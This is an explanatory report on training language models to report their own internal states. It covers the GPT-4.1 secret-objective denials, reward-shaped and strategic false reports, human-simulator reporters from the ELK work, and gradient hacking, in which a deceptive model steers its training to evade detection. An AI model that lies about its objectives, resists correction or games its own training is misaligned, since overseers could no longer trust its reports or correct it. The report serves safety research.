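# Risks of training a language model to report on its own internal states

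## What it means for a model to report on its internal states

A self-report is a statement by a language model about what is happening inside it as it works. Models readily produce self-reports but often get them wrong, so researchers have begun training models to report more accurately. This training could change the internal states that the reports are supposed to describe. The model might also learn to shape its reports to earn reward or serve some goal of its own, whether or not they are true.

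How easy it is to catch a false report depends on what the model has to report. Many current models are mixtures of experts, which means their layers contain many small sub-networks (the experts) and a router that picks a few of them for each word. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) trained models to answer questions like "Which expert did layer 17 select for this word?" The router's pick is a number in the computer's memory, so anyone who logs the computation can check the answers.

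There is no such number to check a model's answer against when the question is "Do you believe you are being tested?" An observer can look for signs, such as a pattern inside the model that tends to accompany exam-like prompts, but somebody has to decide what the pattern means, and they may be wrong. Unlike the answer to the expert question, this answer can't be checked directly, even though this is the sort of question people most want answered.

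### Weights, activations and training

A language model reads text as a sequence of words or parts of words and computes a probability for each one that could come next. It does this in layers, often several dozen. At each word position, a layer receives a long list of numbers from the layer below, does arithmetic on it and passes a changed list upward. These numbers are called activations, and they are computed anew for every text. The arithmetic also depends on a much larger set of numbers, the weights, which stay the same from one conversation to the next. An internal state is the activations or some property computed from them, such as the router's pick.

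Training changes only a model's weights, but the new weights produce different activations from the same sentence. Most of the difficulty in this subject comes from that change in activations.

Researchers often read a property out of a model's activations by fitting a probe, which is a small classifier. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes one from earlier work. The experimenters give the model short first-person sentences, some of which describe a moral wrong, and fit a formula to its activations that separates the sentences about wrongs from the rest. The formula multiplies each activation by a coefficient, adds up the results and checks which side of a threshold the total falls on. Geiping argues that a probe, though it looks objective, is itself an interpretation because somebody fitted it to data, and that for many properties no independent signal exists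 to correct it against.

This report discusses two training methods. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, researchers supply prompts with the answers they want and adjust the model's weights to make those answers more probable. If *x* is the prompt and *y* is the wanted answer, training lowers −log *p*(*y* | *x*), which is zero when the model is certain to give *y* and grows without limit as the probability of *y* approaches zero. For self-reports, *y* is a label stating what the internal state was. Researchers get this label from a log of the computation, a probe, or their knowledge of something they built into the model.

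In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Chatbot developers commonly get the scores from human raters, and often train a second model to predict the raters' judgments. This process doesn't require anyone to know the true answer, and a rater who cannot see the model's internal state can only judge a report by whether it sounds right.

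Developers also have ways to limit how much of the model the training disturbs. An adapter is a small set of extra weights added alongside the original ones. Training changes only the extra weights, and switching them off brings back the original model exactly. A KL penalty (short for Kullback–Leibler) leaves the weights free to move but charges for changes in what the model outputs. With *p*₀ for the next-word probabilities of a reference model, usually the model before training, and *p* for those of the model in training, the quantity to minimise becomes

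$$L = L_{\text{report}} + \beta \sum_{t} p_0(t)\,\log\frac{p_0(t)}{p(t)}$$

where the sum runs over every possible next word *t*, and β sets the price of drifting. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, use a term of this kind and adjust β from batch to batch to keep the drift within a budget. The penalty applies to outputs. Two networks can give nearly identical probabilities and arrive at them by different internal routes, so a low KL value is no guarantee that the activations stayed where they were.

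### Who reports on whom

In the simplest arrangement, the same weights produce both the report and the state it describes. Geiping uses shared weights, and Tang and colleagues mostly do too. A single update can then change the report, the state and the connection between them. When accuracy rises, the model may have become better at reading its state, or the state may have become easier to report. A label logged before an update also describes the network as it was then, not as it is now. Training does not change a saved copy of the original model, but a report from the trained model is no longer straightforwardly a report about that copy. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), models trained on a fixed set of explanations of their base model's behaviour ended up explaining their own current behaviour more faithfully than those explanations did. Reports can therefore track a changing model even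 when the labels stay fixed, though the experiments covered only narrow tasks, one per model.

A reporting adapter keeps the weights trained to report separate from the weights being examined. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made several hundred variants of one open model, each with a small adapter that implanted a known behaviour, such as downplaying fire risks or bringing tidal pools into any conversation. They froze the original model and these adapters, then trained one further adapter across the variants so that attaching it to any of them makes that variant describe its own implanted behaviour. They could then attach the same adapter to models it had not been trained on.

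Training in this arrangement can change only the reporting adapter. Removing the adapter restores the original audited model, so the training cannot have taught that model to hide anything. While the adapter is attached, however, it changes the activations, so the report technically comes from a slightly different network. Tang and colleagues also tried a stricter version, which keeps the adapter off while the model processes the text and turns it on only for the question about that text. The activations for the text are then identical to the original model's.

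The cleanest way to separate the reporter from the model it describes is to use two models. Researchers freeze the target model, record its activations, and train a second model, the verbalizer, to describe those activations in words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a verbalizer that has found signs of Claude suspecting a test when Claude wrote nothing to suggest it. Because the target is never updated, it cannot learn to please or mislead anyone, unless developers later start training it on the verbalizer's output. The verbalizer can still make things up. It may also be less accurate than a model reading itself, which is a reason besides convenience to want self-reports. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned to describe internal features do better on their own features than on another model's.

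### Why anyone wants the reports

Auditors want self-reports because a model's behaviour can look fine even when the goal behind it is not. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 an open task and a secret one, and told it to keep the second one secret. In one scenario, the model had to arrange travel for conference visitors while booking only American Airlines, however much more it cost. When asked afterwards whether it had a hidden objective, the model denied it every time. Shenoy and colleagues also worry that fine-tuning can leave a model with habits its developers never intended and don't know about. If the model could tell developers what it had learned, they would have much less searching to do.

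The other motive is welfare. If an AI system had experiences or desires that mattered morally, people would want to know, and the usual way to find out with humans is to ask. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a welfare assessment that relies heavily on interviews. The model rated its feelings about potentially troubling aspects of its situation at 4.41 on average, on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral. 93.9% of responses also included the caveat that the model might be answering positively only because it was trained to, and it most consistently refused to consent to training that shapes its self-reports. Anthropic doubts that the caveat comes from advanced self-awareness and suggests that the training data may have contained discussions of this problem, which would make the caveat an unreliable self-report too.

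### The proposal of Perez and Long

*Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (Perez and Long, 2023) proposes a way to make a model's self-reports informative. Researchers would train the model on many questions about itself that have known answers, such as whether it will get a problem right, which part of the input most influenced its answer, and whether it has a neuron that represents a particular feature. They would then test it on whole categories of question left out of the training. If it did well, they would ask it questions whose answers nobody can check, such as whether it feels pain, wants anything, or is conscious. Perez and Long hope that a model that has learned to apply concepts like "uncertainty" to itself accurately and honestly will do the same with "desire".

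Perez and Long recommend that developers discard any example from human-feedback training in which the model makes claims about its own moral status, so that raters never push those claims either way. They also recommend giving a control model similar questions that need no self-knowledge, such as the average accuracy on a school maths test instead of the model's own accuracy. Only the difference between the two models' answers should count as evidence from introspection. Even with these precautions, Perez and Long say they are not confident that their approach will work.

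The weak point is the step from questions whose answers can be checked to questions whose answers can't. Held-out categories can't test this step, because someone has to be able to mark the answers, so those questions are checkable too. The two groups also differ in ways that could easily matter. Human writing contains many reports of pain but almost nothing about which expert layer 17 picked. Users, raters and companies may all prefer one answer about consciousness to another, but nobody minds which expert it was. Geiping reread the proposal and found that almost all the training questions are verifiable and the target questions are not.

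There is some evidence that training a model to be honest on one task makes it more honest on others. Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully said whether the answer had been right. In tests where the model had a secret objective, the F1 score for detecting it by direct questioning rose from 0 to 0.98. (F1 combines the share of real cases caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) But the objective was written in plain text in the model's instructions, so the model only had to be willing to repeat it and didn't need to read its own activations. The results were less encouraging in *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), where experimenters induced a pain-related state that changed a model's behaviour. Training could get the model to name the state without error,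 but the experimenters' attempts to elicit a report of it produced almost nothing beyond what matched controls gave.

The hope can also fail on the checkable questions themselves, because a model can answer them correctly without drawing on the state it is asked about. For a network with fixed weights, the text determines the activations, so a model can learn to predict facts about the activations from the text without using the activations in question. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly says it is a transformer-based language model because it learned to say so in training, rather than from examining its internal states.

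Such a report lacks causal grounding. A report is causally grounded if changing the internal state, with the visible text unchanged, changes the report accordingly. Experimenters can test this by overwriting an activation with a chosen value and asking the question again. If the report was accurate before but doesn't match the new value, the model was relying on clues that only correlate with the state, which Tang and colleagues call causal bypass. Singh and colleagues set a stricter standard for introspection. They point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever activations got unusually large. Its output would be causally grounded and correct, but the rule wouldn't be monitoring anything as a state of its own. Causal grounding will often be enough for an auditor.

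### Three ways for a report to be false

Some false reports are accidents. Lindsey added a pattern associated with capital letters to the activations of Claude Opus 4.1, and the model correctly reported something to do with loudness or shouting. It also said the thought was overly intense and stood out unnaturally. Lindsey suspects that the model added these details because of the prompt and that nothing in its activations corresponds to them. Such errors serve no purpose, and better training data or a more capable model might remove them.

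A reward-shaped report is one that training has pushed towards whatever scores well. Perez and Long give the example of a romantic chatbot trained to appeal to users. It learns to say that it has feelings because such answers scored highly, whether or not it has an aim in saying so.

A strategic report is one the model chooses because of the effect it expects the report to have. Perez and Long imagine a system that has no experiences telling a user that it will feel sad unless the user looks something up for it, because saying so gets the task done. The chatbot could use identical words, but it would do so because listeners' reactions shaped its training, whereas this system is acting on the reaction it expects when it speaks. In principle, a strategic report should change when the model has reason to expect a different result, for instance if it learns that nobody will act on the answer.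 But a habit shaped by rewards can also vary with context if the rewards did, so behaviour alone may not show whether a report is strategic or habitual.

GPT-4.1's denials in the secret-task scenarios are close to strategic because they kept a secret, but the goal of keeping it came from the model's instructions. The denials are good evidence that a model can give false reports to serve a goal, but very little evidence about whether training would ever give it such a goal without anyone asking.

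## Theory: how training a report can change the state it describes

Fitting a probe to a frozen model adjusts only the probe, so the measurement does not change the model. But the probe learns during fitting, so a good score may reflect what the probe has learned more than what the model represents.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested whether a probe reads information from a model's activations or learns the task itself. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary had a random tag, so that "cat" might always count as tag 17. ELMo had never learned the random tags, so a probe could only do well by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe with one hidden layer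 scored 97.3% on the real parts of speech and 92.8% on the random tags. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, did almost as well on the real parts of speech (97.2%) but much worse on the random tags (71.2%). The gap between the two scores, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, was 4.5 points for the larger probe and 26 for the linear one.

Measuring selectivity can reverse a conclusion about the model. Linear probes identified parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 points against 26). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's higher accuracy may come from its making individual words easier to identify.

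Control tasks also have limits. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they don't resemble language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so pure memorising is the best strategy. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, adds that it is unclear how to build control tasks for properties of whole sentences. This is a problem when probing for a suspicion of being tested, which isn't really a property of single words. Some newer probes give the classifier less room to memorise. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), the probe is the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, applied to data not used to compute it. The experimenters still compare it with random labels and random directions.

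Even a selective probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Belinkov describes two studies that tested this by altering activations, with different results. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for subject-verb agreement to adjust activations, and the model then did better on sentences designed to test agreement. Elazar and colleagues erased properties such as part of speech and found that removing a property could make little difference to the model's predictions, even if the property was easy to probe for. Belinkov concludes that probing can support relative claims, such as that a property is easier to extract from one layer than from another, but that finding out what a model uses requires an intervention.

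A language model trained to report on its own internal states is a bit like a probe with billions of weights, so it has ample capacity to memorise its training examples. Training can also change the states the model is reporting on, a problem that doesn't arise with a probe on a frozen model.

### Two ways to reduce the error

Write *r* for the report, *a* for the state and θ for the weights, and suppose that both *r* and *a* depend on θ. Training on the squared error gives

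$$L(\theta) = (r - a)^2, \qquad \nabla L = 2\,(r - a)\,(\nabla r - \nabla a)$$

The gradient ∇*L* is the rate at which the loss rises as each weight increases, and a training step moves every weight a little in the opposite direction. The ∇*r* term moves the report towards the state, as the researchers intended, while the ∇*a* term moves the state towards the report. On a frozen model ∇*a* is zero, so only the report can move. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) trained small networks with a loss of this form, and note in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems* that it favours neither change.

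A small example shows how far the second term can reduce the loss by itself. Let the input *x* be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the state be *a* = *wx*, with *w* starting at 2, so the state starts as +2 or −2. Suppose the report has no access to *x*. The best constant report is 0, halfway between the two values, so the report stays there and the loss is *w*². The gradient is 2*w*, and with a step size of 0.1 each update multiplies *w* by 0.8. After two steps, *w* has gone from 2 to 1.6 to 1.28, and the loss from 4 to 2.56 to 1.64. After ten steps the loss is below 0.05. On a training chart this looks like a model learning to report on itself, even though the report is 0 throughout.

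A researcher might catch this by dividing the error by the variance of the state. In the example that ratio is 1 at every step, which means that the report explains none of the variation. But this check can easily fail when the report captures another part of the state. Let the state be *a* = *u* + *wx*, where *u* is another input of +1 or −1, independent of *x*, and let the report equal *u*. The error is still *w*², but the variance is now 1 + *w*². The report explains 20% of the variation when *w* is 2 and 50% when *w* is 1. The report is the same in both cases, and the percentage rises only because the part of the state it misses has shrunk.

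Real models also have other work to do, which limits how far the state can move. Suppose the main task needs *a* to equal 2*x*, so that its loss is (*w* − 2)², and give the report loss a weight of *k*. Training then minimises

$$(w-2)^2 + k\,w^2, \qquad \text{which is lowest at } w = \frac{2}{1+k}$$

| Weight on the report, *k* | Final *w* | Main-task loss | Report loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
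| 0.05 | 1.90 | 0.009 | 3.63 |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.16 | 2.56 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Any positive *k* moves the state. The second row seems the most worrying because it would be easy to miss. The main task's loss curve is flat at its optimum, so the first small movement barely raises that loss. The report loss falls by 0.37 while the main-task loss rises by 0.009. Steady benchmark scores after self-report training are therefore weak evidence that the internal states did not change.

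Something similar happens in real networks, although the clearest demonstration doesn't involve self-reports. In *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) trained image classifiers to turn each picture into a list of numbers that matched a second list representing its label. Training could change both lists. The loss reaches zero if every picture and label has the same list, but then the classifier can only guess. On two standard image collections, accuracy on the training pictures rose quickly and then declined while the loss kept falling. In a simplified model that they solved mathematically, this collapse happens only if there are some examples the network can't classify consistently, because otherwise nothing pushes the labels' lists together. For self-reports, the counterpart of those examples would be whatever part of a state the report can't follow, which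 in a large model could be most of it.

### Treating the state as a fixed target

The obvious remedy is a stop-gradient, which removes the ∇*a* term. The software computes the state as usual but treats it as a constant when calculating the update. In the first example, *w* then stays at 2 and the loss stays at 4, correctly reflecting that the report contains no information about the state. When Yao and colleagues added a stop-gradient and a small extra layer, accuracy levelled off at a high value and the labels stayed distinct.

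In supervised fine-tuning of a language model, the label is usually a word or a number, such as "expert 12", so gradients can't pass through it to the state it was derived from. The most direct form of the problem, in which the state shifts to match the report, should therefore be rare in the experiments relevant here.

But the report and the state still share weights. Suppose the state is *a* = *w* and the report reads it at half strength, *r* = *w*/2. With *w* at 2, the report is 1 and the target is 2. A step of size 0.1 with the target held fixed raises *w* to 2.1, because a larger *w* makes the report larger. The report is now 1.05, which is closer to the old state, but the state has moved to 2.1, so the error has grown from 1 to 1.05. If training can also adjust the factor of one-half, the report comes to match the state within a few steps, and the state settles near 2.14. The state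 has grown instead of shrinking, which was also not the purpose of the training. It grows because the report is computed from the state, so one way to improve the report is to make the state easier to detect.

Some theory on when fixed targets are enough comes from work on agents that learn an internal summary of their situation by predicting their own next summary. A summary that never changes predicts itself perfectly, so training can also push these agents to collapse to a constant summary. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, proved that a fixed target prevents this collapse if the network computing the summary is linear and the predictor is always the best possible one for the current summary. In the experiments in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), removing either the fixed target or the optimal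 predictor made the summaries begin to collapse. A language model that is only beginning to learn to report meets neither condition of the proof, because it isn't linear and is far from an optimal predictor.

Ni and colleagues also tested fixed targets with non-linear networks on twenty small grid-world tasks, measuring how many independent dimensions the summary used. The summary kept its dimensions when the targets were computed from a slow average of past weights. It lost some when the targets were recomputed from the current weights at each step, and more when the targets had no protection. This evidence is suggestive at best, because an agent with no self-prediction also lost dimensions, which Ni and colleagues attribute to how rarely the tasks give a reward.

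A slow average keeps the target steady, but the target then reflects a mixture of earlier models, while a self-report is supposed to describe the current one.

### Adapters and output penalties

A stronger remedy is to keep the trainable weights from affecting the state at all, as Tang and colleagues did by leaving the adapter off until the question. In *Activated LoRA*, Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025) prove that with this kind of adapter, every internal state before it switches on is identical to the original model's. They wanted speed, since the model can then reuse computation it has already done, but the proof also means that training the report cannot change the states it describes, provided they come before the adapter switches on.

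Greenewald and colleagues also found that their adapters sometimes needed more trainable weights than ordinary ones to do equally well. They suggest that an ordinary adapter can change how the model processes the earlier text, compressing what the answer will need into a form the model can easily use when it processes later words. This is the same effect as in the half-strength example, but in a working language model and described by engineers who were not studying self-reports. It implies that some of an ordinary reporting adapter's accuracy could come from rearranging the state it reads.

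The guarantee that training leaves the reported state unchanged covers only what the model computes before the adapter is switched on. It therefore applies when the model is asked "What was happening when you read that sentence?" but not when it is asked "What is happening in you as you answer?" Developers would also lose the guarantee if they later merged the adapter into the main weights, or kept training those weights to improve the reports. Even when the state is unchanged, the report may be false, since the adapter can still learn to guess from the text.

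A KL penalty can miss a large change in the state because it acts only on outputs. Suppose a later layer multiplies the state by *v*, so that the output is *vwx*, with *v* starting at 1 and *w* at 2. If *w* falls to 0.2 and *v* rises to 10, the output stays the same and the KL penalty is zero, but the report loss in the first example falls from 4 to 0.04.

A rescaling like that is fairly harmless, since a researcher could fit a new probe and recover everything. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) shows that models with nearly identical outputs can differ in more serious ways. For a broad class of models that includes GPT-style language models, if two models give exactly the same output probabilities, then under a mild condition their final-layer representations differ only by a reversible linear transformation,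 such as a rotation or a stretch. But if the probabilities differ at all, however small the KL divergence, there are pairs of models that close whose representations no linear transformation can match. In the paper's construction, both models favour the same answer for every input but arrange the alternatives differently in their representations. As the models grow more certain, they give the alternatives almost no probability, so the different arrangement barely affects the KL divergence.

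This proves that such pairs exist but doesn't show that training finds them. A fine-tuned model starts as a copy of its reference and may stay close to it. Nielsen and colleagues found trained image classifiers that performed about equally well with quite different representations, but in tests on synthetic data, wider networks tended to be more alike, which is mildly reassuring for large models. Their theorem covers only the final layer, but a KL penalty protects earlier layers no better. Geiping trained with such a penalty and still saw many of the internal quantities change. A KL penalty is probably worth using because it discourages large changes of every kind, but researchers will have to measure the activations to know whether they changed.

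### Why stale labels mislead

If training changes the state, labels collected beforehand become outdated. Suppose the state is a yes or no, and after some training it matches the stored labels on 70% of texts. A model that reports its current state perfectly will now score 70%. Because the text determined the old state, a model could instead use the text to predict the old label. If those predictions are right 80% of the time, training will favour them over accurate reports. With fresh labels, accurate reports would score 100% and training would favour them instead.

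Geiping makes this argument more strongly. If a label describes a state that no longer occurs, the model can improve its score only by estimating the label from context instead of reading the state. He therefore never stores labels, and the training code takes each answer from the same computation in which it scores the report. He also gives only a tenth of the usual weight to any example that a simple lookup table, based mainly on the word in question, would have got right. This applies the concern behind Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to training, since an example that the model can answer by memorising words teaches it little about reading its own state.

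Stale labels don't always do this. In *Introspective Coupling*, the best counterexample, models trained on fixed labels explained their current behaviour better than the behaviour those labels described. In one task, the experimenters planted a hint in a multiple-choice question and asked the model whether its answer would change without the hint. Where the old label and the model's current behaviour disagreed, the trained model's explanation matched its current behaviour 79% of the time. On two other tasks, judging personal disputes and refusing requests, the figures were 82% and 63%. These results depended on a KL penalty that kept behaviour close to the original model's. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old model better than the new one.

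A plausible reason is that "say what I would do" is a simple rule, and when the labels are mostly right, it fits them better than any other rule that is easy to learn. When the experimenters deliberately corrupted some of the labels, the effect held as long as at least 70% matched the model's current behaviour, and broke down at 60%. But 70% can't be a general threshold. *Introspective Coupling* replaced all of the labels with ones from a different model, which agreed with the original model's own on only 53% of examples. The trained model still explained itself better than it explained either the original model or the one that supplied the labels, though its accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

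These results concern behaviour, so they are less reassuring about reports on activations. A model asked what it would answer can run much the same computation that produces the answer. It has no comparable way to answer "Which expert did layer 17 select?", because it never ordinarily has to put the expert's number into words. The clues in the text may then be easier to learn from than the state, and Geiping's warning seems more likely to hold.

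### When a changed state is an improvement

A changed state is not necessarily a worse one. Suppose that the state is *wx* plus some leftover variation that no later layer uses. Training shrinks this variation because the report can't predict it, and shrinking it doesn't hurt the main task. The model can then report the state more accurately, and an outsider's probe can read it more easily. Premakumar and colleagues favour this reading. They found that networks trained to predict their own activations became simpler, and they argue that such networks should also be easier for others to predict. Geiping goes further and counts changes that make a state easier to access as a goal of the training. An auditor might reasonably accept a slightly different model if it is easier to inspect.

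The difficulty is that the report loss treats useful information and leftovers alike. It pushes against whatever the report can't follow, and only the main task defends what matters. The main task doesn't need the information to stay where it was, either. Return to the report that cannot see *x*, and give the model a second activation, *b* = *vx*, that nobody asks about. Let the main task need only the sum *a* + *b* to equal 2*x*. The combined loss is now

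$$(w + v - 2)^2 + k\,w^2$$

and for any positive *k* its minimum is at *w* = 0 and *v* = 2. The main task is solved perfectly. The report says that the state is 0, which is true, and an outside probe on *a* would agree. All of the information about *x* has moved to *b*. The model has no aim in any of this, and an auditor who checked the report against the state it describes would find nothing wrong. To notice the move, the auditor would have to look for *x* in activations that the report was never about.

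## Theory: how a report could become strategic

Training that compares a report with the model's logged internal state at least rewards accuracy. In reinforcement learning, the score may instead come from a rater who can't see the state, and the reports can then become less truthful while the state stays the same.

### Reward without an aim

Suppose developers ask a model whether it has any goals they should worry about. Let *p* be the probability that it gives a reassuring answer, and let raters give reassurance a reward of 1 and disclosure a reward of 0, so that the average reward is *p*. The model computes *p* from a number called a logit, written *z* here:

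$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad \frac{d\,(\text{average reward})}{dz} = p\,(1-p)$$

At *p* = 0.5 the gradient is 0.25, so one training step of size 1 adds 0.25 to *z* and raises *p* to about 0.56. After ten steps *p* is about 0.87. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the report is true, so the model becomes more reassuring at the same rate whether or not it has something to disclose. The model doesn't need a goal or any understanding of the raters for this to happen.

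Catching some of the false reassurances may not fix this. Suppose the model has something to disclose. Raters catch a false reassurance with probability *c* and give it 0, and they give an honest disclosure a reward of *d*. The gradient becomes *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *c* − *d*). If disclosure gets no reward, training favours false reassurance even when raters catch nine out of ten, though it moves a tenth as fast as if they caught none. Training favours disclosure only when *d* is greater than 1 − *c*, so raters who catch half of the false reassurances have to give disclosure a reward above 0.5. The same arithmetic applies if a model grades its own work and the grade sets its reward.

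The factor *p*(1 − *p*) also makes the habit slow to reverse. At *p* = 0.99 the factor is 0.0099, about a twenty-fifth of its value at *p* = 0.5. The model then discloses in only one answer in a hundred, so developers who start rewarding disclosure have very few disclosures to reinforce.

### When every label is correct

A model could learn to report the wrong thing even if raters label every example correctly. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), of the Alignment Research Center, illustrate this in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with an imagined AI system that guards a diamond. Part of the system is a predictor, which forecasts what a security camera will show after a given series of actions. If a thief is going to put a fake picture in front of the camera, the predictor has to represent that somehow to forecast the image. The developers therefore train a reporter to read the predictor's activations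 and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it only on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

The reporter could learn to find whatever represents the diamond in the activations and put that into words, which Christiano and colleagues call a direct translator. Or it could learn to predict what a person watching the forecast video would believe and report that, which makes it a human simulator. Both answer every training question correctly, so they have the same loss. They differ only when a thief fools the camera, in which case the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. Labelling mistakes favour the human simulator. If people mislabel 20 of 1,000 training questions, a perfect human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and a perfect translator matches only 980.

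Christiano and colleagues were concerned with facts about the outside world, but self-reports have the same ambiguity. To answer "Do you believe you are being tested?", a model could draw on whatever represents that belief, or it could estimate what a developer reading the conversation would conclude. The second method is a form of causal bypass, and both methods receive the same training signal as long as the developer's conclusions are right.

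Christiano and colleagues looked for a solution by playing a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes a situation where the method would still produce a human simulator. The situation can be unlikely, as long as it is possible.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes several ways to improve the training data. A trusted person could stage a diamond theft that fools other viewers and then label it truthfully. That would expose a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer, but not one that simulates a viewer who checks for every trick a person could think of. The second reporter would still miss a trick that relies on physics unknown to humans. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but gradient descent may acquire some knowledge far more efficiently than any process that also helps people understand it. People could also adopt whatever model of the world makes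 the best predictions, but that model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, so they couldn't use it to label questions about diamonds.

Other proposals penalise features that a human simulator is expected to have. A human simulator must contain a model of human reasoning, so developers could penalise complexity. But as the predictor grows, translating its activations into human concepts may become steadily more complicated, while the model of a human stays the same size. Penalising computation looks more promising because a translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. This penalty fails if the training questions are so easy that simulating a human takes little computation.

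Developers could also penalise reporters for reading activations that the predictor computes late, since the predictor has to work out what happens in the room before it can work out what the camera will show. This would fail if a thief disables the camera and steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. The predictor then has to work out what people will believe before it can work out whether the theft happens, and a reporter that stops as soon as it has an answer will say that the diamond is safe. Checking answers for consistency across similar situations might help too, unless the reporter learns to keep a false story consistent. Christiano and colleagues admit that their argument against consistency checks is far from conclusive, and Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%.

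The Alignment Research Center then ran a contest for new proposals, and its *ELK prize results* (2022) describes the main ideas among the 197 entries. One idea that is important for self-reports is to reward a reporter for giving different answers when the predictor's activations differ but the video is the same. A human simulator that looks only at the video would not earn this reward. But a reporter could use the activations as random numbers to choose among stories a person would find plausible, and its answers would then depend on the state without describing it. A test of causal grounding therefore has to check that, when the state changes, the new report matches the new state.

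Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalized the argument as theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if the model considers it the most probable answer. If an evaluator makes mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, every model that always achieves the best possible score is dishonest and simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method with no preference among equally capable models may still produce a model that simulates the evaluator.

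The result for perfect evaluators shows only that training doesn't guarantee honesty. Real training finds some solutions more easily than others, and honest reporting could be one of the easy ones. Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to admit mistakes, and it then also admitted secret objectives, which gives some reason for hope. The theorem also assumes that feedback depends only on the model's behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest using readings of the model's internals as well. But a model can be in an internal state without having an accurate belief about it, and a self-report that is honest in their sense would then be wrong.

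*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes another solution. Developers vary the quality of the evaluator during training, make the model's answers depend on that quality, and afterwards ask for the answer that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. This works if the model extrapolates correctly from the evaluators used in training. But it could instead learn only to satisfy the best of those evaluators, which would fit the training data equally well.

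A human simulator is not strategic, because its answers don't depend on what people will do with them. But it has learned to predict what its checkers will believe, and a strategic reporter would need the same ability.

### Steering training from the inside

A model with a goal of its own might try to influence how training changes it, which is called gradient hacking. The idea first appeared in a footnote in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The footnote describes a trained model that pursues an objective its developers did not intend, and behaves well in training so that the objective survives.

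*Gradient hacking* (Hubinger, 2019) gives an example that closely fits self-reports. Developers have a tool that detects deceptive reasoning inside a model, but it takes so many resources to run that they use it only once, after training. A deceptive model that knew this could try to steer training towards a version of itself that behaved the same way out of habit, without any deceptive reasoning. If the developers asked that version whether it was reasoning deceptively, it could truthfully say no. Hubinger's solution is to run the tool throughout training.

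A model could influence its training only by changing how its loss responds to changes in its weights. Hubinger suggests that it could check its own objective and perform terribly if the objective had changed. Any change to the objective would then raise the loss, so gradient descent should preserve the objective.

*Thoughts on gradient hacking* (Ngo, 2021) argues that a model couldn't preserve its objective through training by failing whenever the objective changes. If the model fails only past a sharp threshold, the gradient doesn't reflect that failure beforehand, so training keeps moving the objective until a step crosses the threshold. If the failure grows gradually, it can hold the objective in place for a while, but the model has to keep failing slightly, and training will change whatever makes it fail.

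A small example shows how. Let *x* be the distance the objective has moved, and *c* the strength with which the model sabotages itself in response:

$$L = -x + c\,x^2$$

The −*x* term is the pressure for change. With *c* = 2, the loss is lowest at *x* = 0.25, so the resistance initially seems to work. But training can also alter the weights that *c* depends on, and it lowers *c* because the loss rises with *c* at a rate of *x*². With a step size of 0.1, training halves *c* in about a hundred steps. By then *x* has reached about 0.46, and *c* is falling faster.

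The general objection to gradient hacking is that gradient descent adjusts every weight that contributes to the loss, including any that produce the resistance. It also uses only the slope of the loss at the current weights, so a model can't influence it by being set up to perform much worse after some later change, or by trading a higher loss now for a lower one later.

Ngo quotes a reply from Hubinger, who expects a deceptive model to have an almost perfect score already, so that it only has to resist random drift. The example supports Hubinger, because without the −*x* term the loss is lowest at *x* = 0, where *x*² is also zero and training doesn't reduce *c*. Ngo doubts that the case matters much, because advanced models will face tasks too complex for a perfect score and developers can always set harder ones. In self-report training, a false report raises the loss on questions where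 developers recognise it as false, and training works against it, but on questions where they accept it as true the loss doesn't rise, which is very close to the situation Hubinger describes.

Attempts to build a gradient hacker have had little success. A commenter on Hubinger's post tried to train an image classifier to misread one handwritten digit while keeping at zero the gradient that would correct the error, but further training on correct labels corrected the error anyway. *Obstacles to gradient hacking* summarises a long online discussion that produced neither a good example nor a proof that none can exist. According to *Extremely naive gradient hacking doesn't work* (2022), Hubinger no longer endorses the example of a model that checks its own objective.

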